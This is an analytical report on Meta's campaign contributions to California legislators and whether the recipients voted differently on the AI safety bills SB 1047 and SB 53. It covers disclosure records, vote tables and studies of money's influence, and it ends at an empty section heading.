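# Meta's political contributions in California and the votes on the AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53

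## How are Meta's contributions to California politicians disclosed?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gives corporate money to candidates for the California Legislature and statewide office. It also builds large AI models, and in 2024 and 2025 the Legislature passed two bills on the safety of such models: SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and SB 53, which he signed. Meta gave money to many of the people who decided those bills. Its published list of state contributions includes $4,900 in December 2021 to a re-election committee of Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote both bills, and $13,400 in October 2022 to Governor Gavin Newsom's campaign, as well as contributions to dozens of other legislators. The payments are legal and the records are public, but the records are messy enough that a careless count can be 50% too high.

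### The two bills

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale hardly any model had reached in 2024. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state attorney general could have sued. Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models, opposed the bill. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law based on models' size and cost would miss smaller models that might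 be just as dangerous.

Wiener introduced a lighter bill the next year. SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. It has no shutdown or audit requirement. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect at the start of 2026.

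Under the state constitution, a bill passes only if a majority of all the members of each house vote for it, which means 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. A bill that gets 40 ayes and no noes in the Assembly fails, so not voting has the same effect on the outcome as voting no. The roll call, the official record of each member's vote, lists separately the members who did not vote but doesn't give their reasons. Some are ill or out of the building, and others would rather not go on record against a colleague's bill.

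### What a company may give

Federal law bars corporations such as Meta from contributing to candidates for Congress or president. In 2011, Meta set up a political action committee (PAC), a separate fund for employees who wish to support federal candidates. California has no such ban on corporate contributions. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) oversees the state's campaign finance law, and its manual for large donors, *Major Donor Committees* (2020), states that corporations may contribute whether or not they are from California, with restrictions on foreign corporations.

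California limits direct contributions, the money that a company itself pays to a candidate's own campaign committee. For a legislative candidate, the limit was $4,900 per election in 2021–22 and $5,500 in 2023–24, and it is $5,900 in 2025–26. The 2025–26 figure comes from the FPPC's *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*, and the 2023–24 figure from *California FPPC Updates Campaign Contribution Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The 2021–22 figure matches a chart on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, and Meta's largest single payment to a legislative candidate in 2021 and 2022 was also $4,900. The limits are higher for statewide office. In 2025–26 a company may give $9,800 per election to a candidate for lieutenant governor, attorney general or insurance commissioner, and $39,200 to a candidate for governor, up from $9,100 and $36,400 in the previous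 cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, so a legislative candidate can receive $11,800 from one company over a full cycle, according to Inside Political Law's *California Adopts New Contribution, Gift Limits for 2025-2026* (2025).

Meta tracks these limits closely, judging by its list. On 2 October 2020 it gave $4,700 to each of five state senators' committees for 2022. In December 2021, when the limit was $4,900, it gave the same five committees another $200 each. These sums are small compared with the cost of a campaign. Even $5,900 is less than half of one percent of the state's voluntary spending ceiling for an Assembly general election in 2025–26, which is $1,373,000.

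The limit does not apply to independent expenditures, which outside committees known as super PACs make without coordinating with a candidate. Meta now funds such committees too. The limit also does not cover behested payments, which go to charities and other organizations at an official's request. Meta has made 34 behested payments totaling $1,245,000, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

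### One payment through the records

According to its own list, Meta gave $4,900 to the re-election committee of Brian Maienschein, an Assembly member from San Diego, on 30 September 2022, 39 days before the general election. The size and timing of the contribution meant that Meta had to report it within 24 hours. California sets this deadline for major donors, defined as those who give $10,000 or more of their own funds in a calendar year, when they give a candidate $1,000 or more in the 90 days before that candidate's election. The donor files Form 497, a one-page electronic report, and the committee that receives the money files one too.

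Maienschein's committee then had to itemise the payment on its Form 460, the regular statement of what a campaign raises and spends. Money received in early October 2022 had to be reported in the statement due on 27 October, so a voter could have seen it before election day.

Meta later gave a fuller account on Form 461, where major donors list their contributions. A responsible officer, or the company's lawyer or accountant, signs the form under penalty of perjury. The FPPC sets two regular deadlines, 31 July for the first half of the year and 31 January for the second. Meta's contributions had already passed $10,000 in February 2022, so the Maienschein payment belonged on the form due at the end of January 2023. The law firm Buchalter explains in *2022 Major Donor Filing Requirements and Contribution Limits* (2024) that a donor's first report of the year may be the quick Form 497, with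 the Form 461 to follow.

The 24-hour rule rarely applies in odd-numbered years such as 2025, when SB 53 came to a vote, because no regular election is near. A donor that gives $10,000 or more to elected state officers between January and March, or between July and September, must file an extra Form 461 at the end of the following month. Meta could therefore wait until 31 October to report a contribution made in July 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill. Recipients must report large payments sooner. A state candidate has ten business days to report a contribution of $5,000 or more, even outside an election period. Meta's usual maximum of $4,900 in 2021–22 was just below that threshold, but the later maximums of $5,500 and $5,900 are above it.

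All these state forms go into Cal-Access, the California Secretary of State's public database of campaign finance and lobbying filings. Cal-Access keeps electronic filings exactly as submitted. Staff log paper filings but do not enter their details. This matters little for Meta, because a state donor that gives $25,000 or more in a year must file electronically. Anyone can download the whole database through the Secretary of State's *Raw Data Campaign Finance and Lobbying Activity*, which the office updates daily. A replacement system was still awaiting certification in early 2026, according to the FPPC (2026).

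Meta's own list is easier to read because it gives each payment one line, with the state, office, recipient, date and amount. The edition covering 2013 to 2023 stops in June 2023, more than a year before the Legislature passed SB 1047, but Meta has since posted lists for 2013–2025 and for 2026 and promises an update every six months. The list contains some errors (Wiener appears once as "Weiner"), and its dates rarely match those reported by the recipients. For example, Meta dates its $4,900 payment to Maienschein 30 September, while state data gives 5 October. The dates most likely differ because Meta records when it sent the money and the committee records when it arrived. Anyone matching the two sources has to allow for a gap of about a week.

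Meta says that its Head of Global Policy oversees contributions to state candidates, with help from a team drawn from the public policy, public affairs and legal departments. A committee of independent directors oversees the contribution policy. The company says it supports candidates whose stances are consistent with its "public policy views and business interests", and that it makes no contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". Readers cannot check the claim about expectations against campaign forms. The preference for like-minded candidates matters when interpreting the votes, because if Meta picks people who already agree with it, its recipients might vote its way more often than other legislators even if the money changed nobody's mind.

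### Spellings, repeats and future offices

A search for Meta's contributions can miss some of them because the company's name is recorded in several ways. *Meta Platforms Inc. (Facebook)*, a page in the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters' Digital Democracy database of California politics, lists ten names that CalMatters staff have linked to the company, including "META FKA FACEBOOK" and "FACEBOOK, INCCORPORATION". Government sources share no common identifier for an organisation, so people have to judge which entries belong together. Recipients type in their donors' names, which probably explains why SomaliScan, a website that republishes campaign records by donor name, has separate pages for two spellings of Meta's name. The only state payments on *Meta PLatforms, Inc*, spelled with a capital L, are to a committee of Anthony Portantino, then a state senator, while *Meta Platforms Inc* lists 18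 other state entries and none for Portantino.

Some of those 18 entries repeat the same payment. Assembly member Matt Haney appears three times with $4,900 on 18 July 2022. Three such payments would total $14,700, far over the $9,800 that the law then allowed for a primary and a general election together, and Meta's own list has only one, dated 12 July. Lisa Calderon's $2,000 from October 2022 and Mike McGuire's $5,500 from October 2024 also appear three times each. Excluding one payment to a political committee, the page's entries for politicians add up to $69,900, or $45,100 without the repeats.

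Amended filings are the most likely cause of the repeated entries. A filer who finds a mistake in a Form 497 submits a new one with the amendment box ticked, and a donor who files Form 461 online may submit a complete corrected statement. Cal-Access keeps every version, so a payment that appears in an original filing and two corrected versions will show up three times in any extract that doesn't discard the older ones.

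Two details fit this explanation. First, entries unrelated to Meta also repeat. SomaliScan's *Rick Chavez Zbur for Assembly 2022* lists a transfer of $140,363.09 from an Assembly member's old committee to his new one twice, and SomaliScan's *Cecilia Aguiar Curry for Assembly 2024* lists a law firm's $5,500 payment twice. Second, the site marks Meta's state payments as type A, and Schedule A of Form 460 is where a committee lists the money it has received. If the two letters mean the same thing, the copies come from successive versions of the recipient's statement, not from a mixture of the donor's and recipient's forms. The extract has no filing numbers, so it isn't enough to trace Haney's three entries to particular amendments. The raw Cal-Access files include filing and amendment numbers, and keeping only the latest version of each filing should remove most of the duplicates. Adding Meta's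 Form 461 to the recipients' Form 460s would reintroduce duplicates.

Relying on committee names can cause another kind of error. California limits legislators to 12 years in office, and many open an account for their next campaign long before they leave. Meta gave $4,900 to "Atkins for Lt. Governor 2026" in December 2021, when Toni Atkins led the state Senate. McGuire's $5,500 went to his 2026 insurance commissioner committee while he led the Senate, and Maienschein received another $3,000 in October 2024 through a 2030 attorney general account. All three were sitting legislators, but a count of committees with "Assembly" or "Senate" in their names would miss these payments. Some money also goes into officeholder accounts, which have their own limits.

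The solution is to match payments to people, as Digital Democracy does. CalMatters' *Rick Chavez Zbur* lists every receipt under his name, whichever committee received it, including a negative $2,000 that looks like a returned donation. A surname alone is not enough to identify the recipient. Meta's list has $4,700 for "Weber for Assembly 2020" and, a year later, $4,900 for "Weber for CA Assembly 2022". The first committee belonged to Shirley Weber, who left the Assembly to become secretary of state, and the second to her daughter Akilah Weber, who won the vacant seat.

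## Who received Meta's money before and after the SB 1047 vote?

Meta opposed SB 1047. Rob Sherman, its vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent Wiener a five-page letter about the bill in 2024. He wrote that Meta shared the senator's aim of safe development, but he faulted the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

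Open source mattered to Meta because the company publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers a model learns in training, and can't recall downloaded copies. Critics feared that the threat of liability would discourage Meta from publishing future models, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, which reported from a meeting where Wiener insisted that he supported open source. Microsoft and Google also sent lawmakers long letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that the companies' letters contained little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

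An aye on SB 1047 therefore went against Meta's stated position. A no went with it, and so in effect did not voting.

### Ninety-two legislators in 18 months

Meta gave widely before SB 1047 existed. On 23 December 2021 alone, Meta's list shows payments to 57 California politicians, 55 of them state legislators. Thirty-five of the 57, including Wiener, received exactly $4,900, the limit for one legislative election. Nothing in the list distinguishes Wiener from the other 34. He introduced SB 1047 more than two years later, on 7 February 2024, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

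Meta's payments continued through the 2022 elections and resumed in June 2023. Over those 18 months, Meta gave to 97 different California politicians. Of these, 92 were legislators, including 14 Republicans, and the other five held or sought statewide office.

One of the five was Newsom. Meta reports giving his campaign $13,400 on 20 October 2022, less than three weeks before he won re-election and 23 months before he vetoed SB 1047. It had also given him $6,800 in 2013, when he was lieutenant governor. Meta had therefore contributed to both the bill's author and the governor who vetoed it. It's hard to learn more from either case, because there is only one governor and he can't be compared with someone who faced the same decision without Meta's money. The legislators are easier to compare because dozens of them voted on the same question on the same afternoon, and only some had received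 a contribution from Meta.

### The June 2023 payments

The contributions closest to the vote in the list's 2013–2023 edition are from June 2023, when Meta gave $86,100 to 18 politicians. It gave another $157,500 to six political committees, including $65,000 to the California Democratic Party, $15,000 to the California Republican Party and $25,000 to the LGBT Caucus Leadership Fund.

Thirteen of the 18 politicians received $5,500, the new limit for a legislative election. Senator Josh Becker received $4,100. Meta had already given his committee $6,900 for the 2024 race, so the new contribution brought the total to $11,000, exactly the limit for two elections. Meta apparently chose the amount to reach that limit.

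| Recipient | House and party | Amount | Final vote on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecilia Aguiar-Curry | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Marc Berman | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Jesse Gabriel | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Blanca Pacheco | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Diane Papan | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
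| Robert Rivas | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Phil Ting | Assembly, Democrat | $3,000 | Aye |
| Jim Wood | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Aye |
| Jasmeet Bains | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | No |
| Joe Patterson | Assembly, Republican | $2,500 | No |
| Stephanie Nguyen | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 | Not voting |
| Heath Flora | Assembly, Republican | $2,500 | Not voting |
| Angelique Ashby | Senate, Democrat | $5,500 | Not available |
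| Toni Atkins | Senate, Democrat | $5,500 | Not available |
| Josh Becker | Senate, Democrat | $4,100 | Not available |
| Steve Padilla | Senate, Democrat | $5,500 | Not available |
| Vince Fong | Assembly, Republican | $2,500 | Left office before the vote |

The Assembly votes come from the official roll call of 28 August 2024 in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which lists 48 ayes and 16 noes. It doesn't list the 15 members without a recorded vote. They are the members left after removing those 64 from the 77 who answered the roll that morning and the two who were away ill. The 80th seat was vacant because Fong had gone to Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the result as 41 to 9, most likely because members could still add their votes after the bill had reached its majority.

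This report does not have the four senators' final votes on SB 1047. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 votes to 9 on 29 August, but FastDemocracy gives that tally without names. Ashby and Becker both voted aye in committee on 16 May, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047*, but that was on an earlier version of the bill, and a committee vote is not a reliable guide to a final one. The comparisons below therefore use only the Assembly.

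Not voting was almost always a choice. All 77 members present, including Flora and Nguyen, voted for both the bill just before SB 1047 and the one just after it. Nguyen was chairing when SB 1047 passed, but that doesn't explain her missing vote, because she had voted aye on three other bills while chairing earlier that afternoon. The record includes no reason for either member's missing vote.

### Recipients and non-recipients

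Nine of the 13 Assembly members in the June batch (69%) voted aye, compared with 48 of 79 members (61%) in the whole Assembly. Meta's recipients were therefore slightly more likely than their colleagues to support a bill that Meta opposed.

Party accounts for most of that. Of the 62 Democrats, 46 voted aye (74%), but only two of the 17 Republicans did (12%). Any group with many Democrats will tend to support the bill, whoever funded its members, so the fair comparison is among Democrats. Of the 11 Democrats who received money in June 2023, nine voted aye (82%), compared with 37 of the other 51 (73%).

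Recipients still voted for the bill more often than the others did, contrary to Meta's position, but if one of the nine had voted no, the recipients' share would have dropped to 73%, the same as the others'. A group of 11 Assembly Democrats picked at random would include nine or more ayes about 41% of the time.

This group might also lean towards aye because of the posts some of its members held. Rivas was Speaker by the time of the vote, Wood was Speaker pro Tempore, and Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that first heard the bill in the Assembly. Leaders of the majority party tend to vote with the majority. Meta says that its federal PAC considers whether a candidate could work on issues relevant to the company. If Meta's lobbyists think the same way in Sacramento, they would give to people in such posts regardless of those people's views on AI.

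Of the 79 Assembly members who could vote on SB 1047, 50 had received a direct contribution from Meta between December 2021 and June 2023.

| Assembly members | Number | Aye | No | Not voting | Share voting aye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who received money | 44 | 32 | 5 | 7 | 73% |
| Other Democrats | 18 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 78% |
| Republicans who received money | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 17% |
| Other Republicans | 11 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9% |
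| All who received money | 50 | 33 | 7 | 10 | 66% |
| All others | 29 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 52% |

The comparison in the bottom two rows is misleading because it ignores party. Recipients were 14 percentage points more likely than other members to have voted aye, but 88% of recipients were Democrats, against 62% of the others. If every member had voted aye at the average rate for their party, 67% of recipients and 51% of the others would have done so, almost the same as the actual shares.

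Among Democrats the gap is reversed, with recipients five points less likely to vote aye. We would expect this if Meta's money bought votes, or if Meta chose people who already agreed with it. But the gap is tiny, and two more ayes among the 44 Democratic recipients would nearly have closed it. The share of Democrats who voted no was 11% in both groups, so the gap comes from members who didn't vote. Two of those nine Democrats, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were away ill. The six Republican recipients are too few to draw any conclusions from.

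Democratic recipients seem a little friendlier to the bill than other Democrats if we count only the June 2023 batch, but a little less friendly if we count the full 18 months. Since the direction of the difference depends on the dates chosen, there probably isn't much of an effect, or at least not one that can be detected from 62 people's votes.

The comparison group also has problems. Most of the 18 Democrats without a contribution first won their seats in 2022, so they also differ from the recipients in seniority. They may have received contributions from Meta after June 2023. Some may also have benefited indirectly, through help from party and caucus committees that Meta funded.

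### The Democrats who received the most

One pattern does fit a link between Meta's contributions and votes for its position. Seventeen Assembly Democrats had received the legal maximum from Meta for the 2022 elections, two payments of $4,900. Ten of them voted aye (59%), compared with 36 of the other 45 Democrats (80%). Three of the 17 did not vote, and four voted no: Jacqui Irwin, Evan Low, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Luz Rivas. Only three other Democrats voted no.

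This gap is larger than any of the others. Chance alone would produce one at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The $9,800 cutoff was also chosen after looking at the data, and anyone who tries enough cutoffs will eventually find one that separates the groups.

Even if the pattern is real, Meta is unlikely to have bought votes on SB 1047 with these payments, because it made them in 2021 and 2022, before the bill existed. More likely, Meta gave the most to Democrats it already liked, and some of them later disliked the bill for their own reasons. Low, for instance, represented part of Silicon Valley. The money could still have affected the vote indirectly, by helping friendly legislators stay in office or making it easier for Meta's lobbyists to get meetings, but the roll call alone can't show which explanation is right.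 Ten of the 17, including the Speaker, still voted for the bill.

### After the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about five weeks before the 2024 general election. If Meta wanted to thank the legislators who had opposed the bill, or stop giving to those who had supported it, its contributions that autumn would be the first place to look.

Meta gave six legislators a total of $23,000 between 23 October and 1 November, excluding repeated entries, according to state data listed under two spellings of the company's name. SomaliScan's page for one spelling lists $5,500 each to Assembly member Chris Ward and Senator Mike McGuire, $4,500 to Senator Brian Jones, $3,000 to Brian Maienschein and $2,000 to Senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh. Its page for the other spelling lists another $2,500, to Senator Anthony Portantino. Jones and Ochoa Bogh are Republicans and the rest are Democrats.

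The two Assembly recipients, Ward and Maienschein, both voted aye, while 31 Assembly members voted no or did not vote. Ward received the full limit for one election two months after voting for the bill, which is some evidence against a strict policy of punishing supporters. The two votes are very weak evidence about whether Meta favoured opponents. Two Democrats chosen at random would both have voted aye about 55% of the time, and the result would be an even split if recipients listed under some other spelling included two who voted no.

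The two SomaliScan pages probably leave out some legislators who received money from Meta, because they show none of the 18 payments to politicians that Meta reported for June 2023.

The Senate recipients don't settle the question either. Jones had withheld his vote on SB 1047 in committee in May, but he also led the Senate's Republicans, and McGuire led the chamber. A company that wants to be heard has reason to give to both men in any year. Portantino and Maienschein were in their last weeks as legislators and would not vote on the next AI bill, so Meta's contributions to them seem meant more to maintain old relationships than to influence future votes.

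Data are missing for the most important months, from SB 1047's introduction to its veto. The 2013–2023 edition of Meta's list stops on 26 June 2023, and the SomaliScan pages show no state contribution from then until 23 October 2024. The pages also show nothing between 1 November 2024 and the end of that year.

Opposition grew during those months. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the noes rose to nine by the end of August. Irwin and seven other Democrats voted aye in an Assembly committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*, but Irwin voted no on the floor ten weeks later. The last known payment to Irwin before the vote was in September 2022, so the known payments can't by themselves explain a change of mind in the summer of 2024. A contribution that July or August would be a possible explanation, but so are the bill's amendments and other companies'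 lobbying.

Meta's newer list, which covers 2013 to 2025, should show whether Meta made a contribution before the floor vote. Cal-Access should also show this for at least the last three weeks before the vote, when the 24-hour reporting rule already covered candidates on the November ballot.

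## Did the legislators Meta funded in 2025 vote differently on SB 53?

The legislators known to have received money from Meta do not appear to have voted differently on SB 53. State data show that Meta contributed directly to five Assembly members between the SB 1047 veto and the end of June 2025, and all five voted for SB 53. But most of the Assembly also voted for it, and Meta had not publicly opposed the bill. Meta made a larger batch of contributions in August, weeks before the final votes, and the available records do not show which legislators received them.

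### The August payments

In August 2025 Meta gave up to $5,900 each, or at most $118,000 in total, to 20 sitting legislators from both parties. These figures come from a CalMatters analysis that Piedmont Exedra republished in March 2026. Meta told CalMatters that the money was meant to help elect candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry".

The timing of Meta's contributions suggests a link to SB 53 but doesn't establish one, because legislators were considering more than 50 AI bills that session. On 20 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee set SB 53 aside for a later decision, and on 29 August it advanced the bill. The Assembly passed it on 12 September and the Senate on 13 September. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant, told CalMatters that companies generally spend more on politics when the government is thinking about regulating them.

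SomaliScan lists two earlier payments, $3,000 to Jacqui Irwin's 2030 lieutenant governor committee on 2 June and $5,900 to Lisa Calderon on 30 June, the second on its page for another spelling of Meta's name. The records don't confirm either legislator as one of the 20. Calderon's payment matches the August maximum, but a payment her committee received in June can't be one Meta sent in August. Meta may have paid her before the others, or CalMatters may have dated the batch by something other than the day of payment, such as a filing date. She may also have received money twice, once for the primary and once for the general election.

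The other names should be public, because Cal-Access and Meta's own list for 2013–2025 should both include the August payments. The SomaliScan pages show no state payment after 30 June 2025, the last day of a reporting period, probably because the site had not yet loaded later filings. Some of the names should have been public before the vote, because a committee that received $5,900 by 28 August had to report it by 12 September. Legislators who received less than $5,000 could wait until the end of January 2026.

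### What Meta wanted

It is much less clear which vote Meta would have preferred on SB 53 than on SB 1047.

Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). In September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that the company favoured regulation that balanced safety with innovation. He called SB 53 a step in that direction, with some room for improvement, according to All Global News' *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*. After Newsom signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, in a statement to KQED for *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

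GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* instead places Meta "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill". However, it cites no statement by Meta against SB 53, and the specific objections it reports come from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that Meta had lobbied on SB 53 earlier in 2025, but companies also lobby to change bills they could accept. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* quotes a Meta spokesperson warning in August that Sacramento's regulatory environment "could stifle innovation". That complaint was about California in general, and Meta made it while announcing its new super PAC.

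Meta's trade groups openly opposed the bill. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations were "opposed unless amended", the Legislature's term for groups that would drop their opposition if certain changes were made. KQED also names TechNet as an opponent. Meta lists the California Chamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group among the organisations it worked with in 2025, but not the Chamber of Progress, and says it doesn't always agree with such groups. The list doesn't prove that Meta stayed friendly in public while leaving its associations to oppose the bill.

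It is unclear whether Meta was content with the final bill or privately hoped it would fail, so the votes are hard to interpret. A recipient who voted aye may have done what Meta wanted or voted against its wishes.

### The final votes

The California State Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7, according to its official journal. Fifty-five of the 60 Democrats voted aye (92%), and none voted no. Of the 20 Republicans, four voted aye, seven voted no and nine did not vote. The 14 members without a recorded vote all voted for a vehicle bill that came up two bills later, so they had not left for the day. As with SB 1047, an early tally was lower, with only 45 ayes in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

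The Senate's final vote in September was 29 to 8, with three senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). LegiScan doesn't give names for that vote, but the Legislature's analysis names the 37 senators who passed an earlier version in May with no votes against. Only three senators missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had previously voted aye. The May version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing facility called CalCompute. In July, Wiener added the duty to publish safety frameworks, after a working group set up by Newsom had recommended more transparency.

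The table lists every legislator known to have received a direct contribution from Meta between the SB 1047 veto and the SB 53 votes, except two who had left the Legislature. Meta's payment to Zbur appears four times in the state data but is counted once here.

| Recipient | House and party | Contributions | Final vote on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Calderon | Assembly, Democrat | $5,900 (June 2025) | Aye |
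| Jacqui Irwin | Assembly, Democrat | $3,000 (October 2024), $3,000 (June 2025) | Aye |
| Chris Ward | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 (October 2024) | Aye |
| Rick Chavez Zbur | Assembly, Democrat | $5,500 (October 2024) | Aye |
| Diane Dixon | Assembly, Republican | $2,500 (October 2024) | Aye |
| Mike McGuire | Senate, Democrat | $5,500 (October 2024) | Not available; aye in May |
| Brian Jones | Senate, Republican | $4,500 (November 2024) | Not available; aye in May |
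| Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh | Senate, Republican | $2,000 (October 2024) | Not available; aye in May |

The four Assembly Democrats voted aye, like nearly all their Democratic colleagues. Four Democrats picked at random would all have voted aye about 70% of the time. Dixon's vote is more unusual, since only four Republicans voted for the bill, but one legislator is too small a sample to show much.

Irwin voted no on SB 1047, received $3,000 from Meta two months later and another $3,000 the following June, and then voted aye on SB 53. The first payment could be read as a reward for her no vote, and her later aye vote as evidence that the money didn't matter, so her case alone could mislead. The simplest explanation for her switch is that SB 53 was a milder bill. Cottie Petrie-Norris also went from no to aye, and Stephanie Nguyen went from not voting to aye.

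Meta's June 2023 payments give a larger group to compare, with nine Democratic recipients still in the Assembly for the SB 53 vote. Seven of them voted aye (78%), compared with 48 of the other 51 Democrats (94%). The gap comes entirely from Jasmeet Bains and Jesse Gabriel, who did not vote. If the five non-voting Democrats were distributed at random, a group of nine would include at least two of them about 16% of the time. Meta had also made the payments more than two years before the vote, and not voting on SB 53 wasn't clearly a favour to Meta.

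Identifying the 20 missing names would be useful, but it could hardly change the comparison among Democrats, whose votes differed too little for contributions to explain much. No Assembly Democrat voted no, including any among the 20. If 12 of the 20 were Assembly Democrats, the probability that all 12 voted aye by chance alone would be about 31%. The bill also had 18 more ayes than it needed in the Assembly and eight more in the Senate, so a donor would have had to change many votes to change the result.

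### Changes before the floor vote

If Meta influenced SB 53, it more likely did so before the bill reached the floor. Legislators amended the bill seven times between February and September 2025, and a company that can't stop a popular bill may still win amendments that make it cheaper to comply with.

August was important because the Appropriations Committee was deciding whether SB 53 would advance. The committee puts bills that would cost the state money on its "suspense file" and decides many of them at one quick hearing. A bill held there usually dies without a floor vote, so its opponents need to persuade only a few people. Two days before the hearing, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. The committee passed the bill 11 to 1 with amendments,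 and the Assembly amended it again on 5 September.

The late changes made the bill easier on developers. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Even $10 million is a small sum for a company of Meta's size, so removing contractors could matter more, since they may also see safety problems.

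An industry coalition that was "opposed unless amended" might have asked for both changes, but the available records don't show who asked for them or whether Meta took part. The governor's staff could have wanted the same changes, since Wiener needed Newsom's signature and had worked with the governor's office on the text. Learning more would require the letters that the trade groups sent to the committees, which normally list the amendments a group wants. The names of the August recipients would also help, because a contribution that month to a member of the Appropriations Committee would deserve more attention than one to a member who voted only on the floor.

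### Do contributions change votes at all?

Even if the records had shown that Meta's recipients voted its way more often than their colleagues, that would not have proved that the money changed their votes. Meta might have chosen legislators who already agreed with it or who held powerful posts.

Political scientists have tried for decades to separate the two, mostly with data from Congress. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and roll-call votes. In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. The paper also compared business contributions with the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce gives members of Congress for voting with business. Members who received more business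 money had higher scores, but the effect of money disappeared when the paper compared each member's scores over time, which removes fixed differences in ideology and district.

Those results apply fairly directly to a $5,900 contribution, because federal law let a PAC give a candidate $5,000 per election and so the sums studied were similar. If contributions of that size rarely change votes in Congress, one from Meta probably wouldn't change a vote on SB 53 either, especially when the legislator's party overwhelmingly supported the bill. The evidence is weaker for obscure provisions that never get their own vote, because roll-call studies can't detect favours in committee amendments.

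Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch avoided that problem by measuring what firms gained overall. In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), they compared firms whose PACs had backed the narrow winners of elections for Congress, governorships and state legislatures with firms whose PACs had backed the narrow losers. Luck largely decides a very close race, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be alike. If politicians repaid their donors, investors should have valued the winners' donors more highly after the election. The researchers also tracked firms' values as the expected outcomes of Senate races shifted during the campaign. They found no benefit with either method and could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a firm's value.

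That limit is tight for an ordinary firm, but Meta was worth more than $1 trillion in 2025, so 0.3% of its value was more than $3 billion. A favour worth $59 million would repay a $5,900 contribution ten thousand times over and still be far too small for this method to detect. The study is good evidence that contributions don't routinely bring companies enormous rewards, but it doesn't show whether Meta got a clause it wanted in one California bill.

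The best evidence that contributions have an effect comes from an experiment on access to politicians, which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. All the group members who would attend were donors, but the group told only some offices this, chosen at random by the researchers. It told the rest only that the visitors were local constituents. Of the offices that knew the visitors were donors, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of the others. Including meetings with other senior aides, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%. Because the researchers assigned the information at random, prior agreement between donors and politicians can't explain the difference.

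A $5,900 contribution could plausibly help a company in the same way. It is more than twice the $2,600 that an individual could give a federal candidate per election at the time of the experiment. But the experiment involved constituents seeking a first meeting, while Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra, and many legislators would probably meet its lobbyists without a contribution. The extra access that $5,900 buys might therefore be small, or it might be something the experiment didn't measure, such as a quicker reply while a committee is rewriting a bill. California's lobbying reports wouldn't settle this, because they list the bills a company lobbied on but not the legislators its lobbyists met.

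## How much more did Meta give to committees than to candidates?

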